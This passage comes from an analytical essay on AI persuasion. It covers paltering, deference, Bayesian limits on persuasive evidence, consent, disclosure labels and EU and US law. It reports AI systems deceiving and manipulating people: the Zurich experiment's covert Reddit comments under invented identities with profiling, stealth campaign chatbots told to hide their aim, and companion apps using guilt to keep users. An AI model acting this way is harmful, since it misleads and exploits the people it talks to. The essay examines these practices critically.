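That remaining effect is a problem for anyone who thinks persuasion is rational as long as the statements used are true. Even among the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguing for a conspiracy raised belief in it by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the first three experiments. Misleading people with true statements, as the historian in the first section did, is called paltering. A model with a vast stock of facts could do it on any subject, and fact-checkers wouldn't catch it because each claim would be true.

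A fourth model in the last experiment, GPT-5.2, mostly would not promote conspiracies. When the researchers told it to argue for a theory, it argued against the theory 62.5 per cent of the time and refused 15.6 per cent of the time, and belief fell by 14 points on average. It had no special instruction to be accurate. So developers can build a model that favours the truth about conspiracy theories, but these are an easy case because the accepted answer usually appears widely in the training text, and a disputed forecast of how many people will ride a tram is much harder.

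People were also more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, they wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. The share of people who would post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points after they heard the case against it. It rose by at most 9 points with any model after they heard the case for it, and none of the rises was statistically significant. The posts were hypothetical, but people seem to apply a higher standard to claims they have to put their names to, which they don't have to do when they vote.

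### Deferring to advice

People who can't judge a claim might still be able to judge its source. Philosophers use "deference" to mean believing something because a particular person said it. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) contrast a physicist who tells you that matter has more than four phases with a friend who tells you not to buy an expensive mountain bike. You defer to the physicist because physicists know about such things. Your friend has no expertise in bikes but points out that you only want one for a flat, paved ride to work, and you can see for yourself that this is a good reason not to buy it.

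Landes and colleagues studied how people respond to moral advice from a language model. Their dilemmas were everyday choices between helping oneself and helping others, like whether to offer your partner the last slice of pizza. In the first study, participants read the same AI-written advice, labeled as coming from either a language model or a human philosopher. They trusted the philosopher more but found both equally persuasive. In the second study, participants first dealt with a model whose advice was either sensible or inappropriate and rambling. The quality of this earlier advice made no difference to how far they followed the model's later recommendations.

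The third study varied the reasons given for the advice. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with no reasons, and absurd reasons may have made the advice less persuasive.

These results cast doubt on the view that people are being rationally persuaded. Mitchell and Douglas's third condition requires that people accept a recommendation because of the reasons given for it, but if it works equally well without those reasons, they probably aren't why people accept it. It would also be reasonable to trust a good source, but then a record of bad advice should have put people off. Landes and colleagues conclude that participants judged whether each answer seemed "good enough". That check would catch an absurd argument, but not a plausible false one.

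The results may not carry over to policy questions, where more facts do persuade more people. Most adults already know the reasons for giving up the last slice of pizza, so hearing them again adds little, but few know what a tram costs per mile. Many philosophers also think deference is worse in moral matters than in factual ones, since someone who believes eating meat is wrong only because a friend said so doesn't understand why it would be wrong. The tram vote raises both kinds of question. The voter can reasonably take an engineer's word for the journey times, but she ought to think through for herself whether homeowners should pay for other people's journeys.

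Evidence from factual topics is mixed. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found no sign that AI became less persuasive when it was presented as a human expert, and takes this as evidence that the facts are what persuade people. But Landes and colleagues' first study also found that the label made no difference, and their third suggests that the reasons didn't either. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, people who trusted AI more moved further in whichever direction it argued, though frequent users of AI moved less. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026), which studied 770 people's conversations with leading models, also attributes the persuasion to trust in AI, along with emotional appeals. Facts and trust probably both contribute, since an unfamiliar fact only convinces someone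 who trusts its source.

### When a convincing argument is weak evidence

The philosopher Ari Deller thinks the damage could spread to nearly everything people believe because of an argument. The reasoning of Deller (2026), in *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, can be spelled out in five steps:

1. Within our lifetimes, AI will become far more persuasive than humans.
2. It may well not become reliably truthful. As McKenna summarises the point, developers can train a system to persuade because people can tell when something has persuaded them, but people are often unable to tell whether it is true.
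3. Very convincing arguments will therefore be common, and many will have false conclusions.
4. Someone who finds an argument convincing will then have little reason to think its conclusion true, because an argument for a false conclusion would probably have convinced them too.
5. So people will lose much of their justification for beliefs that they form through argument, including the true ones.

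Philosophers call the loss in the last step undercutting defeat. *Defeasible Reasoning in OSCAR*, a paper on automated reasoning, describes an undercutting defeater as something that attacks the connection between a premise and a conclusion. In a standard example, a wall looks red, but you learn that a red lamp is shining on it. You then have not much reason to think the wall is red, but no reason to think it is white either. Similarly, learning that a chatbot could have argued just as well against the tram weakens a voter's reason to support it without giving them a reason to oppose it.

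Suppose, for example, that the voter thinks it 50 per cent likely that the tram will pay for itself, and an advocate tries to convince her that it will. She knows from experience that he convinces her 60 per cent of the time when he is right and 20 per cent of the time when he is wrong. If he argued for 100 true conclusions and 100 false ones, he would convince her of 60 true ones and 20 false ones. So if he convinces her about the tram, the chance that he is right is 60 out of 80, or 75 per cent.

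A second advocate convinces her 95 per cent of the time when he is right and 90 per cent of the time when he is wrong. If he is right in 100 cases and wrong in another 100, she accepts 95 true conclusions and 90 false ones, so only about 51 per cent of the conclusions she accepts are true. He is much more persuasive than the first advocate, but his success in convincing her is almost no evidence that he is right.

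The general rule, which comes from Bayes' theorem, is

new odds = old odds × (chance he convinces her if he is right ÷ chance he convinces her if he is wrong).

The ratio is 3 for the first advocate and about 1.06 for the second. If an advocate convinces her 90 per cent of the time when he is wrong, the ratio can never be much higher than that. Even if he always convinced her when he was right, it would be 100 to 90, and her confidence should rise no higher than 53 per cent.

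The rule also shows that Deller's argument doesn't need the first step. If an advocate convinces her half the time, whether it is right or wrong, the ratio is 1 and the advocate should not move her at all. Present systems are far from irresistible. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 48 per cent of people who began by opposing a policy supported it after talking to the AI. But if Costello and colleagues' averages are a guide, AI that isn't told to be accurate may already be about as good at persuading uncertain people of falsehoods as of truths. Very large changes of mind are a partial exception. Sixteen per cent of people moved by 40 points towards the truth and 7 per cent moved as far away from it, so about 70 per cent of such changes were in the right direction, assuming that the groups were equally large and that all the theories were false.

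The second step seems too pessimistic about questions with known answers, given how well the accuracy instruction worked and how GPT-5.2 behaved. A voter who knew her chatbot had such an instruction would have more reason to believe it, but she usually can't see its instructions.

McKenna accepts that super-persuasive AI would have these drawbacks. McKenna also worries about the quantity of arguments it could produce, and the same arithmetic supports that worry. Suppose the first advocate can make many separate attempts, each with the same 60 and 20 per cent chances, and the voter remembers only whether any of them convinced her.

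| Attempts | Chance that at least one convinces her if he is right | Chance if he is wrong | Where she should move from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 67% | 60% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 89% | 53% |

After ten attempts, an honest-looking advocate of ordinary skill is hardly more informative than the super-persuader. Real attempts wouldn't be fully independent, so the advocate's informativeness would decline more slowly. The voter could also prevent the decline by remembering the failed attempts, because an advocate who was right should have convinced her about six times out of ten. But if a campaign tests its arguments on other people first and shows her only the one that worked best, she never sees the failures.

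Deller also expects such systems to encourage motivated reasoning, which means looking for reasons to believe what one already wants to believe. Someone who dislikes the tram could always find a bad argument against it, but can now ask an AI for a good one. The easier it is to get a good argument, the less having one should reassure them that they are right.

### Checking the reasons oneself

The voter in the worked example knows only that an argument convinced her, but someone in her position would usually also know what the argument was. McKenna relies on this point in replying to what *Sophistry on steroids?* calls the Rationality Argument, the view that persuasion by AI makes people's beliefs irrational, or at least less rational.

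McKenna imagines someone who reads a chatbot's good arguments for lower taxes, thinks about them, and becomes less sure that the rich should pay more. That person has responded to new reasons, which doesn't seem irrational. A critic could reply that most arguments about tax cite data that readers can't assess, so readers have to rely on the credibility of whoever cites it. McKenna accepts this but points out that people also lie, make mistakes and obscure things, so relying on AI is no worse than relying on people unless AI is far less reliable than they are.

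People usually have no better option than talking to a chatbot. Hardly anyone can work out tax policy alone. A very well-informed, honest friend would be better than a chatbot, but few people have one for every subject, and a badly informed friend would be worse.

McKenna's reply is convincing for arguments that the listener can check. A voter can check some arguments just by following the steps, as when a chatbot divides the cost of the tram by the number of households. For others, she may already know the facts, such as how long her bus takes, or she can look up a figure or two in the city's budget.

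At three minutes per claim, she would need nearly two hours to check all 37 or so claims that the AI typically made in a conversation in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, but only a quarter of an hour to check a coached debater's claims. She could instead check five of the AI's claims at random. If a quarter of its claims were false, she would have about a 76 per cent chance of finding at least one that was, which would be a good reason to distrust the rest. If only 6 per cent were false, as when Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to be accurate, her chance would be about 27 per cent.

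Spot checks don't help against paltering, because every claim she looks up will be true. She needs to know what the chatbot left out, and the easiest way to find out is to hear the other side. Since a language model will usually argue for either side, she can ask it for the best case against the tram. She may then find both arguments convincing and return to 50 per cent, but that reflects her evidence more accurately than her view after hearing only the first.

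McKenna's comparison with unreliable humans also overlooks that two sources can make equally many mistakes and still differ in how convincing they are when they are wrong. A neighbour who is often wrong about council finances usually sounds vague when pressed. If Maynard is right that a chatbot is just as fluent when it is wrong, its mistakes will do more damage even if it makes fewer of them. For the defence test, this may be the most important point in the debate over rationality. Convincing arguments used to be somewhat easier to produce for true conclusions than for false ones, so finding an argument convincing was modest evidence that its conclusion was true. AI could weaken that evidence without changing how anyone reasons.

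### Human advocates for hire

Barristers, lobbyists and competitive debaters raise the same problem, because they also argue for whichever side they are given. If a juror would have found a barrister equally convincing on the other side, the juror should give the barrister's eloquence no weight.

Courts have safeguards against one-sided persuasion. Jurors know that a barrister is speaking for a client, another barrister replies, and neither may knowingly mislead the court. When a chatbot tries to persuade a voter, it may have no opponent in the conversation, and the voter may not know that it is working for someone. These differences come from the setting rather than from AI itself, since a lobbyist who talks privately to a councillor has much the same advantages.

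AI may also be better than people at arguing for falsehoods. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, arguing for the truth gave language models less of an advantage than it gave human persuaders. The paper suggests that this advantage may shrink further as AI becomes more persuasive, although models might also just argue better for positions they are biased towards. If the difference between models and people is real, how well a hired human advocate argues is still slightly informative, because advocates do a worse job when the facts are against them.

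Hired advocates are also scarce enough that most of the arguments a voter hears come from people who believe them. If anyone can have AI write a case in seconds, she can no longer assume this about a letter in the local paper or a post from a neighbour. She might sensibly start to discount every well-made argument. Then an honest engineer's report on the tram would persuade her less, even if no chatbot had ever changed her mind.

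## What consent to being persuaded requires

A voter might reach a true belief for good reasons and still object to how a chatbot persuaded her. Suppose she asked it about polling hours, and over a week of unrelated questions it steered her towards supporting a proposed tram line. If she later learns that a campaign paid for this, she will probably object that she never agreed to it, even if everything the chatbot told her was true.

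But she never agreed to hear her neighbour's arguments either. He brought up the tram without asking, and most people would find it odd if he had asked. A rule that people must get permission before arguing would also silence anyone with an unpopular opinion. So it is puzzling that covert influence seems to need consent when open argument doesn't.

Open persuasion probably doesn't require permission because the listener can refuse at any point. A voter who can see that her neighbour wants her vote can discount what he says, argue back or go indoors, so asking her first would add little. If he hides his aim, she loses those options and can refuse only beforehand. On this view, people are owed a real chance to refuse, and asking permission is one way to give them one.

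Sometimes people have little chance to refuse persuasion even when it is done openly. McKenna discusses George Tsai's argument that simply presenting someone with evidence can disrespect their autonomy, because the force of an argument is hard to separate from the person making it. For example, an employee whose boss explains over lunch why the tram is a good idea can't easily walk away.

### Five things a person could agree to

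When someone tries to persuade another person, that person could agree to any of these:

1. the contact itself, such as opening the door or the chat window
2. the aim, which is to change their mind about something in particular
3. the identity of the persuader, including who is paying and whether it is a human or a machine
4. the use of personal data to choose or adapt the message
5. the method, such as presenting facts, telling moving stories or making things up

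Agreeing to one of these doesn't mean agreeing to the others, because people consent only to what they understand they are agreeing to. Someone who lets an electrician in to fix a socket has not agreed to let him read her letters. Similarly, the voter might tell a chatbot about her mother's illness to get help with a form. If the chatbot later mentions her mother while arguing for a tram stop at the hospital, she has grounds to complain, even though she started the conversation, knew she was talking to a machine and supplied the information herself.

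Consent to the method is the hardest kind to define. Nobody expects a salesman to list his techniques, and few people could follow a full account of how a company trained its model. A sensible standard is to tell people anything that would probably change whether they continue or how far they trust what they hear. That would include telling them if the AI invents stories or has been instructed to hide its aim. It is less clear whether the standard would cover drafting a dozen replies and sending the one a program predicts will be most persuasive, as Hackenburg and colleagues did.

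### An experiment on people who had asked for arguments

Reddit users who post an opinion on r/changemyview agree to the first two items on the list. The University of Zurich's secret experiment there shows that this consent leaves out a lot.

The researchers posted 1,783 AI-written comments over about four months, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit* reports that they used 13 accounts, some with invented identities. The forum's moderators, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), said the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others.

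A second AI system read users' past posts and guessed their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics to help make the comments more persuasive. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* printed the system's instructions, which included the false claim that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data.

The invented identities were part of the argument. A trauma counsellor's claims about abuse carry weight because of the cases she has seen, so users who believed the invented counsellor were relying on experience that nobody had. The users had agreed to hear arguments, but not to false identities, profiling or taking part in research.

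The researchers wrote to the moderators that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. They thought the subject important enough to justify breaking the forum's ban on AI comments, and said they had checked every comment for harm.

Researchers can sometimes do without consent. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst gives four conditions. The risks must be no greater than those of daily life, the study must be the only way to answer the question, and the knowledge must be worth it. The researchers must also tell participants about the study as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Hurst would have required the Reddit moderators' permission too, as researchers ask a school before studying its pupils.

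The study did badly by these standards. Hurst thinks posing as a trauma therapist probably made the study more than low-risk. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's data, without experimenting on anyone. That method can't show how users would respond in a live discussion, but the Zurich team could at least have approached the moderators first. The moderators say they are happy to help researchers who do.

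The university's ethics committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024 and called it "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the moderators complained, the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. It also said at first that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate.

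Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The researchers, who remained anonymous, then apologised and decided not to publish, and the ethics committee promised stricter reviews and coordination with online communities. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the university later said the lead researcher had left before the experiment began and that none of its staff or students were involved while it ran. A political campaign that did the same thing would not have had to consult an ethics committee.

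### Labels for identity and for aim

The researchers could have labelled each comment as AI-written, but such labels usually don't make text less persuasive. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved support by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although 92 per cent of the people who saw one believed it.

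Some earlier studies, reviewed in *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), found that people rated arguments as less persuasive when they thought an AI had written them. But people can rate an argument poorly and still move towards its conclusion.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared a label that disclosed a chatbot's identity with one that also disclosed its aim. In July 2026, they had 1,500 British adults each talk briefly with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. All participants used the same chatbot, which the researchers presented as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy.

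| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| A notice that they were talking to an AI | 13.1 points |
| The same notice, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

People learned almost nothing new from the identity notice, since at least 98 per cent of each group knew they had talked to an AI. That doesn't explain the result from Gallegos and colleagues, because only 31 per cent of their unlabelled group thought an AI had written the message. Many people seem not to mind where an argument about policy comes from.

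People do mind what the source is trying to do. Those who saw a notice disclosing the chatbot's aim and instructions looked harder for flaws in the arguments, rated the conversation as more manipulative and supported stronger penalties for the campaign. But the notice also quoted the chatbot's instruction not to reveal that it was trying to persuade them. That instruction may have put people off more than the aim itself, and an honest campaign would have no such instruction to disclose. The effect might also weaken as people get used to these notices.

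People who know that someone is trying to persuade them may dismiss good arguments along with bad ones, and the experiment didn't test whether the notice left them better informed. So the result doesn't show that half of the chatbot's usual effect was illegitimate. The remaining 6.3 points are easier to defend, because people who saw the notice knew the chatbot's aim and method and changed their minds anyway.

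Whether a chatbot is labeled as an AI or a human sometimes affects how persuasive it is. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot argue against COVID-19 conspiracy theories. It reduced belief by about 7 points when people knew it was an AI, and by nearly twice as much when they thought it was human. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* had found no such difference. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have become warier of AI and care more about the source when the subject is their health. Their analysis excluded 87 people who doubted they were talking to a human, but this doesn't seem to explain the difference.

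Labelling AI-generated images also reduced belief in what they implied, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in two experiments reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*. This makes sense, because a picture of a crashed tram is evidence of a crash only if it is a photograph of a real one. An argument about the tram's cost, however, can be sound whoever wrote it.

Labeling a comment as AI-written can matter for consent even if the label doesn't change how persuasive the comment is. A patient who reads about the risks of an operation and goes ahead has given better consent than one who never saw them. Similarly, someone who knows that an AI wrote a comment can decide not to reply, keep private details to themselves or ask who is responsible. Many people use r/changemyview because they want to argue with other people. Labeling the AI comments posted there would have respected that choice,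 even if the comments had changed just as many minds.

Researchers know much less about whether people use labels to refuse persuasion. Of the 1,025 participants who reached a notice in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, only five left while it was on the screen, but participants had signed up for a study and had to exchange at least two rounds of messages to finish it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* gives some indirect evidence, reporting that people led to see a chatbot as politically biased became less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again.

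### Whether open persuasion is disrespectful too

Marshall argues in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful* that even honest political persuasion usually involves some disrespect. "Prima facie" means that the disrespect counts against persuasion, but other considerations can outweigh or cancel it. Marshall favours persuasion on the whole, but thinks a justified persuader may still owe someone an apology.

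The argument makes two assumptions about political beliefs. People keep many of them largely for personal reasons, such as belonging to a group, and they also see these beliefs as proof of their own good judgement. Suppose a man's opposition to the tram ties him to his closest friends. Marshall thinks a canvasser then has three options:

- He can ignore the friendships, which is insensitive, because changing the man's mind might cost him those friends.
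- He can tell the man that he only believes this because his friends do, which is uncivil.
- He can quietly adapt his approach to the man's need to belong and to feel clever, which is manipulative.

Marshall's main example of the third option is deep canvassing, which can change minds for months. But the canvassers' non-judgemental manner makes them seem more open-minded than they are, and they don't tell people that their training is designed to lower people's defences. Therapists use similar techniques, but their clients have usually given informed consent.

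Consent can remove the disrespect entirely, but only if the person fully understands what might happen. Marshall imagines a man who believes the moon landing was a hoax and sits at a public booth inviting people to change his mind. A skilled persuader could still wrong him by dismantling his whole view of the world while ignoring signs that this was devastating him. When he invited the argument, he may not have realised how much he could lose.

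Galley (2026) argues in *The Ethics of Persuasion* that people have a moral obligation, though not an absolute one, not to hold back from arguing with someone merely because they doubt that person can respond to reasons. In one example, a professor on his way to lecture about vaccine misinformation meets a pregnant waitress who plans to refuse all vaccines for her child. He says nothing because he assumes she can't weigh the evidence. Galley calls this paternalistic and bases the obligation on the idea that arguing with someone treats them as able to respond to reasons.

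Both could be right, since respect can be a reason both to speak and not to speak in the same conversation. But Marshall seems to overstate how much an open argument interferes with people. Marshall compares it, for example, to hiding the car keys of a cousin who plans to drive to a white supremacist convention. The cousin can't drive without his keys, but someone who hears an argument can still reject it. The comparison fits covert persuasion better, because people can't easily resist what they haven't noticed. Marshall's assumptions also fit party loyalties better than an undecided voter's view of a tram.

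Galley also thinks that a persuader can fail to show respect by leaving no room for the other person to argue back. A campaign's chatbot always lets the voter argue back, but nothing she says will change what the campaign has told it to argue. It is debatable whether that counts as leaving room, and she might reasonably feel that it doesn't.

### People who are easier to influence

Marshall's man at the booth could think clearly when he invited people to argue, but *How to Change Minds Ethically* is about people who may not be able to. Its four norms cover both the outcomes of changing someone's beliefs and the processes involved. A chatbot that poses as a human to correct a health myth, for example, achieves a good outcome through a bad process.

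The article recommends scepticism about beliefs that people form under psychedelics. It also recommends that therapists actively guide patients in judging those beliefs, whereas several recent writers favour a passive approach.

The article places the duty to protect people in a state of doxastic vulnerability on whoever put them in it, so the duty doesn't transfer neatly to children, whose inexperience no AI company caused. Companies still have duties to children, because it is wrong to exploit someone who can't yet judge what is happening. A parent's consent to a homework chatbot covers the child's contact with it and perhaps some use of data, but it doesn't seem to cover an attempt to change the child's politics.

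The duty applies more clearly to lonely users if the product makes them lonelier or more dependent, but the four-week trial of chatbots left it uncertain whether this happens. A company has less excuse if its companion app uses guilt to stop people from leaving, because it is acting directly on their attachment.

The timing of consent also matters. A patient in psychedelic therapy can agree before taking the drug, but someone who accepts a companion app's terms on the first day can't foresee how attached they will be by the sixth month. Companies should therefore ask again before introducing advertising or political persuasion. They should ask outside the intimate conversation, because refusing during it might feel like letting down a friend.

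If someone tells a chatbot that they can't go on, the company running it has good evidence that they are in no state to weigh a sales pitch or a political argument. The company should stop both, whatever the person agreed to earlier, even though it usually didn't cause the crisis. It should still let the chatbot urge them to call a friend or a doctor. That is also persuasion, but hardly anyone would want it to wait for consent.

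The article's case for active guidance applies here, since a chatbot that goes along with a delusion can do harm. But an AI company that decides which beliefs to correct decides for everyone who uses its product, whereas a therapist guides one patient at a time. That is a reason to limit such guidance to matters of immediate safety and well-established fact.

### The same questions for every persuader

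The table applies the five questions to typical cases. The disclosed chatbot begins with a notice stating that it is an AI, who is paying for it, and what it will argue for. The stealth chatbot is an ordinary assistant with a secret instruction, like the one in the field experiment on basic income.

| | Contact | Aim | Identity | Personal data | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television advertisement | Comes with the programme; viewers can look away | Obvious | Sponsor usually named | Little or none | In plain view, though not the research behind it |
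| Targeted post | Comes with the feed; users can scroll past | Usually clear | Sponsor often named | Used, but people rarely know which data | People can't see what others received |
| Canvasser | The voter can close the door | Obvious | Usually clear | May have a file on the voter | Training usually undisclosed |
| Disclosed chatbot | The voter can refuse or leave | Stated | Stated | Needs separate consent | Clear only if the notice explains it |
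| Stealth chatbot | Agreed to for another purpose | Hidden | Known to be an AI, but not whom it serves | May reuse what the voter said for other reasons | Hidden |

Most of these failures predate chatbots. Campaigns used personal data in direct mail, and companies hid behind independent-sounding groups. In 2002 Sony Ericsson hired actors to pose as tourists and ask passers-by to take their picture with its new camera phone. The passers-by agreed to help a stranger and unknowingly took part in a product demonstration. Even the stealth chatbot resembles a doctor who secretly takes money from a drug company and recommends its pills.

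In the Reddit experiment, a few researchers produced nearly 1,800 comments, some with invented experiences, using a system that could profile the people they were answering. Actors could not easily have done the same. A company could go further with an assistant that already has years of a user's private questions.

People can now infer less about a persuader's aim from its identity. A canvasser in a campaign T-shirt wants a vote, and a salesman wants a sale. But the same assistant that suggests recipes and corrects essays could also argue for a tram line, so a voter can know she is talking to an AI without knowing that anyone is trying to persuade her. A notice reading only "AI-generated" would not alert her to the persuasion.

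## Oversight by law and by AI developers

Since August 2026 the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot makers to tell people that they are talking to a machine. The Act doesn't require them to disclose what the machine is trying to persuade people of, although a notice describing a chatbot's aim and instructions halved its effect in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. Other laws fill part of this gap, but lawmakers wrote most of them for advertisements, sales or phone calls. AI companies also have their own rules, but a campaign can avoid them by choosing another model.

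### What the AI Act prohibits

Article 5 of the Act has banned some kinds of AI manipulation outright since 2 February 2025. Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* sets out the two relevant parts. Under the first, Article 5(1)(a), a system is illegal only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
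2. Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. This causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. Someone suffers significant harm as a result, or is reasonably likely to.

National authorities enforce the ban, and eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission has published guidelines on how it interprets the conditions, but Justine Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory notes that these guidelines are not binding.

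DLA Piper (2025) reports that under the guidelines no human needs to have intended any deception, though the ban uses the word "purposefully". Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* gives the same interpretation. The Act therefore avoids the question of whether a machine can have intentions, and a company might break the law with a companion app that learned to use guilt because its training rewarded long conversations.

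The guidelines contrast manipulation with "lawful persuasion", which may appeal to emotion as well as reason but requires an explanation of the system's objectives and how it works. A campaign chatbot would probably need a notice like Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's to fit that description. A chatbot without one would be illegal only if it also met the other three conditions.

The second and third conditions closely follow EU consumer law, and they concern what people do. Suppose a chatbot lies to the tram voter until she believes that the city's engineers are corrupt. If she doesn't act on that belief, her behaviour hasn't changed and the ban doesn't seem to apply. If she votes against the tram because of the lie, she has taken a decision, but a regulator would still have to show significant harm. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists physical, psychological,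 financial and economic harm, and a misinformed vote doesn't fit easily under any of these.

Under the guidelines, regulators should consider scale, cumulative effects and whether the harm is reversible. A campaign of lies that reached a whole electorate might therefore qualify, but one that moved a few thousand people by two points probably wouldn't.

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act prohibits systems that exploit a vulnerability due to someone's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. It doesn't require a manipulative technique, but it does require distorted behaviour and significant harm. An assistant that pushed expensive loans on people it knew to be in debt might well violate it. Someone unusually suggestible after a death in the family isn't obviously covered, so the Act does less for people whose beliefs are temporarily easy to influence than for groups with a lasting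 disadvantage.

### Which duties have started

The EU postponed much of its AI Act in July 2026, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) stresses that the transparency duties in Article 50 mostly took effect on 2 August as planned. Chatbot makers must ensure that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose it. Publishers must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A campaign whose staff check its AI-written articles could probably publish them without a label.

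Article 50(2) also requires AI companies to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), this duty applied to new systems from 2 August 2026, while older ones had until 2 December. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that this extension did not cover the duties on chatbots and deepfakes. The marks may help a platform detect a fake picture, but a voter can't learn a chatbot's purpose from them.

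Another delay, to the Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, matters more for persuasion. Annex III classes systems as high-risk if their makers intend them to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. It exempts tools that voters never deal with directly, such as software for planning a campaign. Makers of high-risk systems will have to assess risks, allow for human oversight and build in automatic logging, which could give regulators records to inspect. These duties start on 2 December 2027, more than seven months after the first round of the French presidential election. They do not apply to a general assistant that nobody intends to influence votes, even if millions of people ask it about politics.

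### European rules on political advertising and selling

The EU's regulation on political advertising, Regulation 2024/900, has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Each political advertisement must carry a label that names the sponsor, identifies the vote it concerns and discloses any targeting. A fuller notice must state who paid and how much. Campaigns may use personal data to target people online only if those people provided the data themselves and explicitly agreed to this use. Profiling by political opinion or ethnicity is illegal.

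The regulation covers messages that campaigns spread "by any means", so it probably covers a chatbot that a campaign pays for or runs itself. A chatbot could easily show the label at the start. The limits on targeting are harder to apply, because nobody has selected the voter in advance and the chatbot can use whatever she mentions during the conversation.

Strict rules can also drive companies out of a market. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertisements in the EU shortly before the regulation took full effect, and Meta blamed its "unworkable requirements". Their withdrawal removed some paid political messages but left feeds and chatbots in place.

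Commercial persuasion is more tightly regulated. The 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans businesses from misleading consumers, through statements or omissions, and from putting undue pressure on them. It applies equally to posters, salesmen and chatbots because it depends on a message's effect on the buyer rather than its form. But it protects only decisions about buying and using products, not votes. A separate media directive bans subliminal advertising on television and video platforms.

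### American law and free speech

The United States has no equivalent of Article 5. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices in commerce, including false claims and misleading omissions that would affect a reasonable customer's decision. This authority covers a chatbot selling a phone as well as a television advertisement, but it generally does not extend to a campaign asking for votes.

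The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates phone calls that use AI voices. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls that used an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice to discourage them from voting in the primary. The next month, the FCC ruled that AI voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law, so callers generally need consent before using one to call a mobile phone. It later fined the consultant responsible $6 million. The ruling applies whether or not a call is deceptive, but it doesn't cover typed conversations. A 2025 Supreme Court decision lets trial judges reject the FCC's reading of the law.

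Some older rules apply only to messages that are alike. In federal elections, paid phone campaigns need a sponsor's disclaimer if they make more than 500 identical or "substantially similar" calls within 30 days. A chatbot might word every call differently, so its calls might not count as similar. Regulators could treat all calls made under the same instructions as similar, which seems reasonable because the campaign wrote those instructions once for everyone.

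Since 2019, California has made it illegal to hide a bot's artificial identity in order to deceive people into buying something or to influence their vote. A newer California law, in force since January 2026, requires makers of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is an AI where users might be misled, and to have a plan for users who talk about suicide. Every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be children to take a break. The newer law doesn't prohibit companion chatbots from recommending political candidates.

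The First Amendment limits how much further American governments can go in regulating persuasive AI. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and refused to treat false statements as generally unprotected. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-made election content. Courts accept disclosure requirements more readily. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld rules that make political advertisers identify themselves, but in 2019 an appeals court stopped Maryland from forcing newspapers to publish records of the political advertisements on their websites. Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's own output is protected speech, although a campaign that writes its chatbot's instructions has a good claim to be speaking through it.

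| Rule | Advertisements | Feeds | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | If an AI system manipulates people and significant harm is likely | Same | Same |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Deepfakes and marks on AI-made media | Deepfakes and marks on AI-made media | Must disclose that they are AI, but not their aim |
| EU political advertising regulation | Yes | Paid posts, not ordinary ones | Probably, if a campaign runs them |
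| EU and US consumer law | Selling only | Selling only | Selling only |
| FCC ruling on artificial voices | Automated calls | No | Spoken calls only |
| California's companion law | No | No | Companions only |

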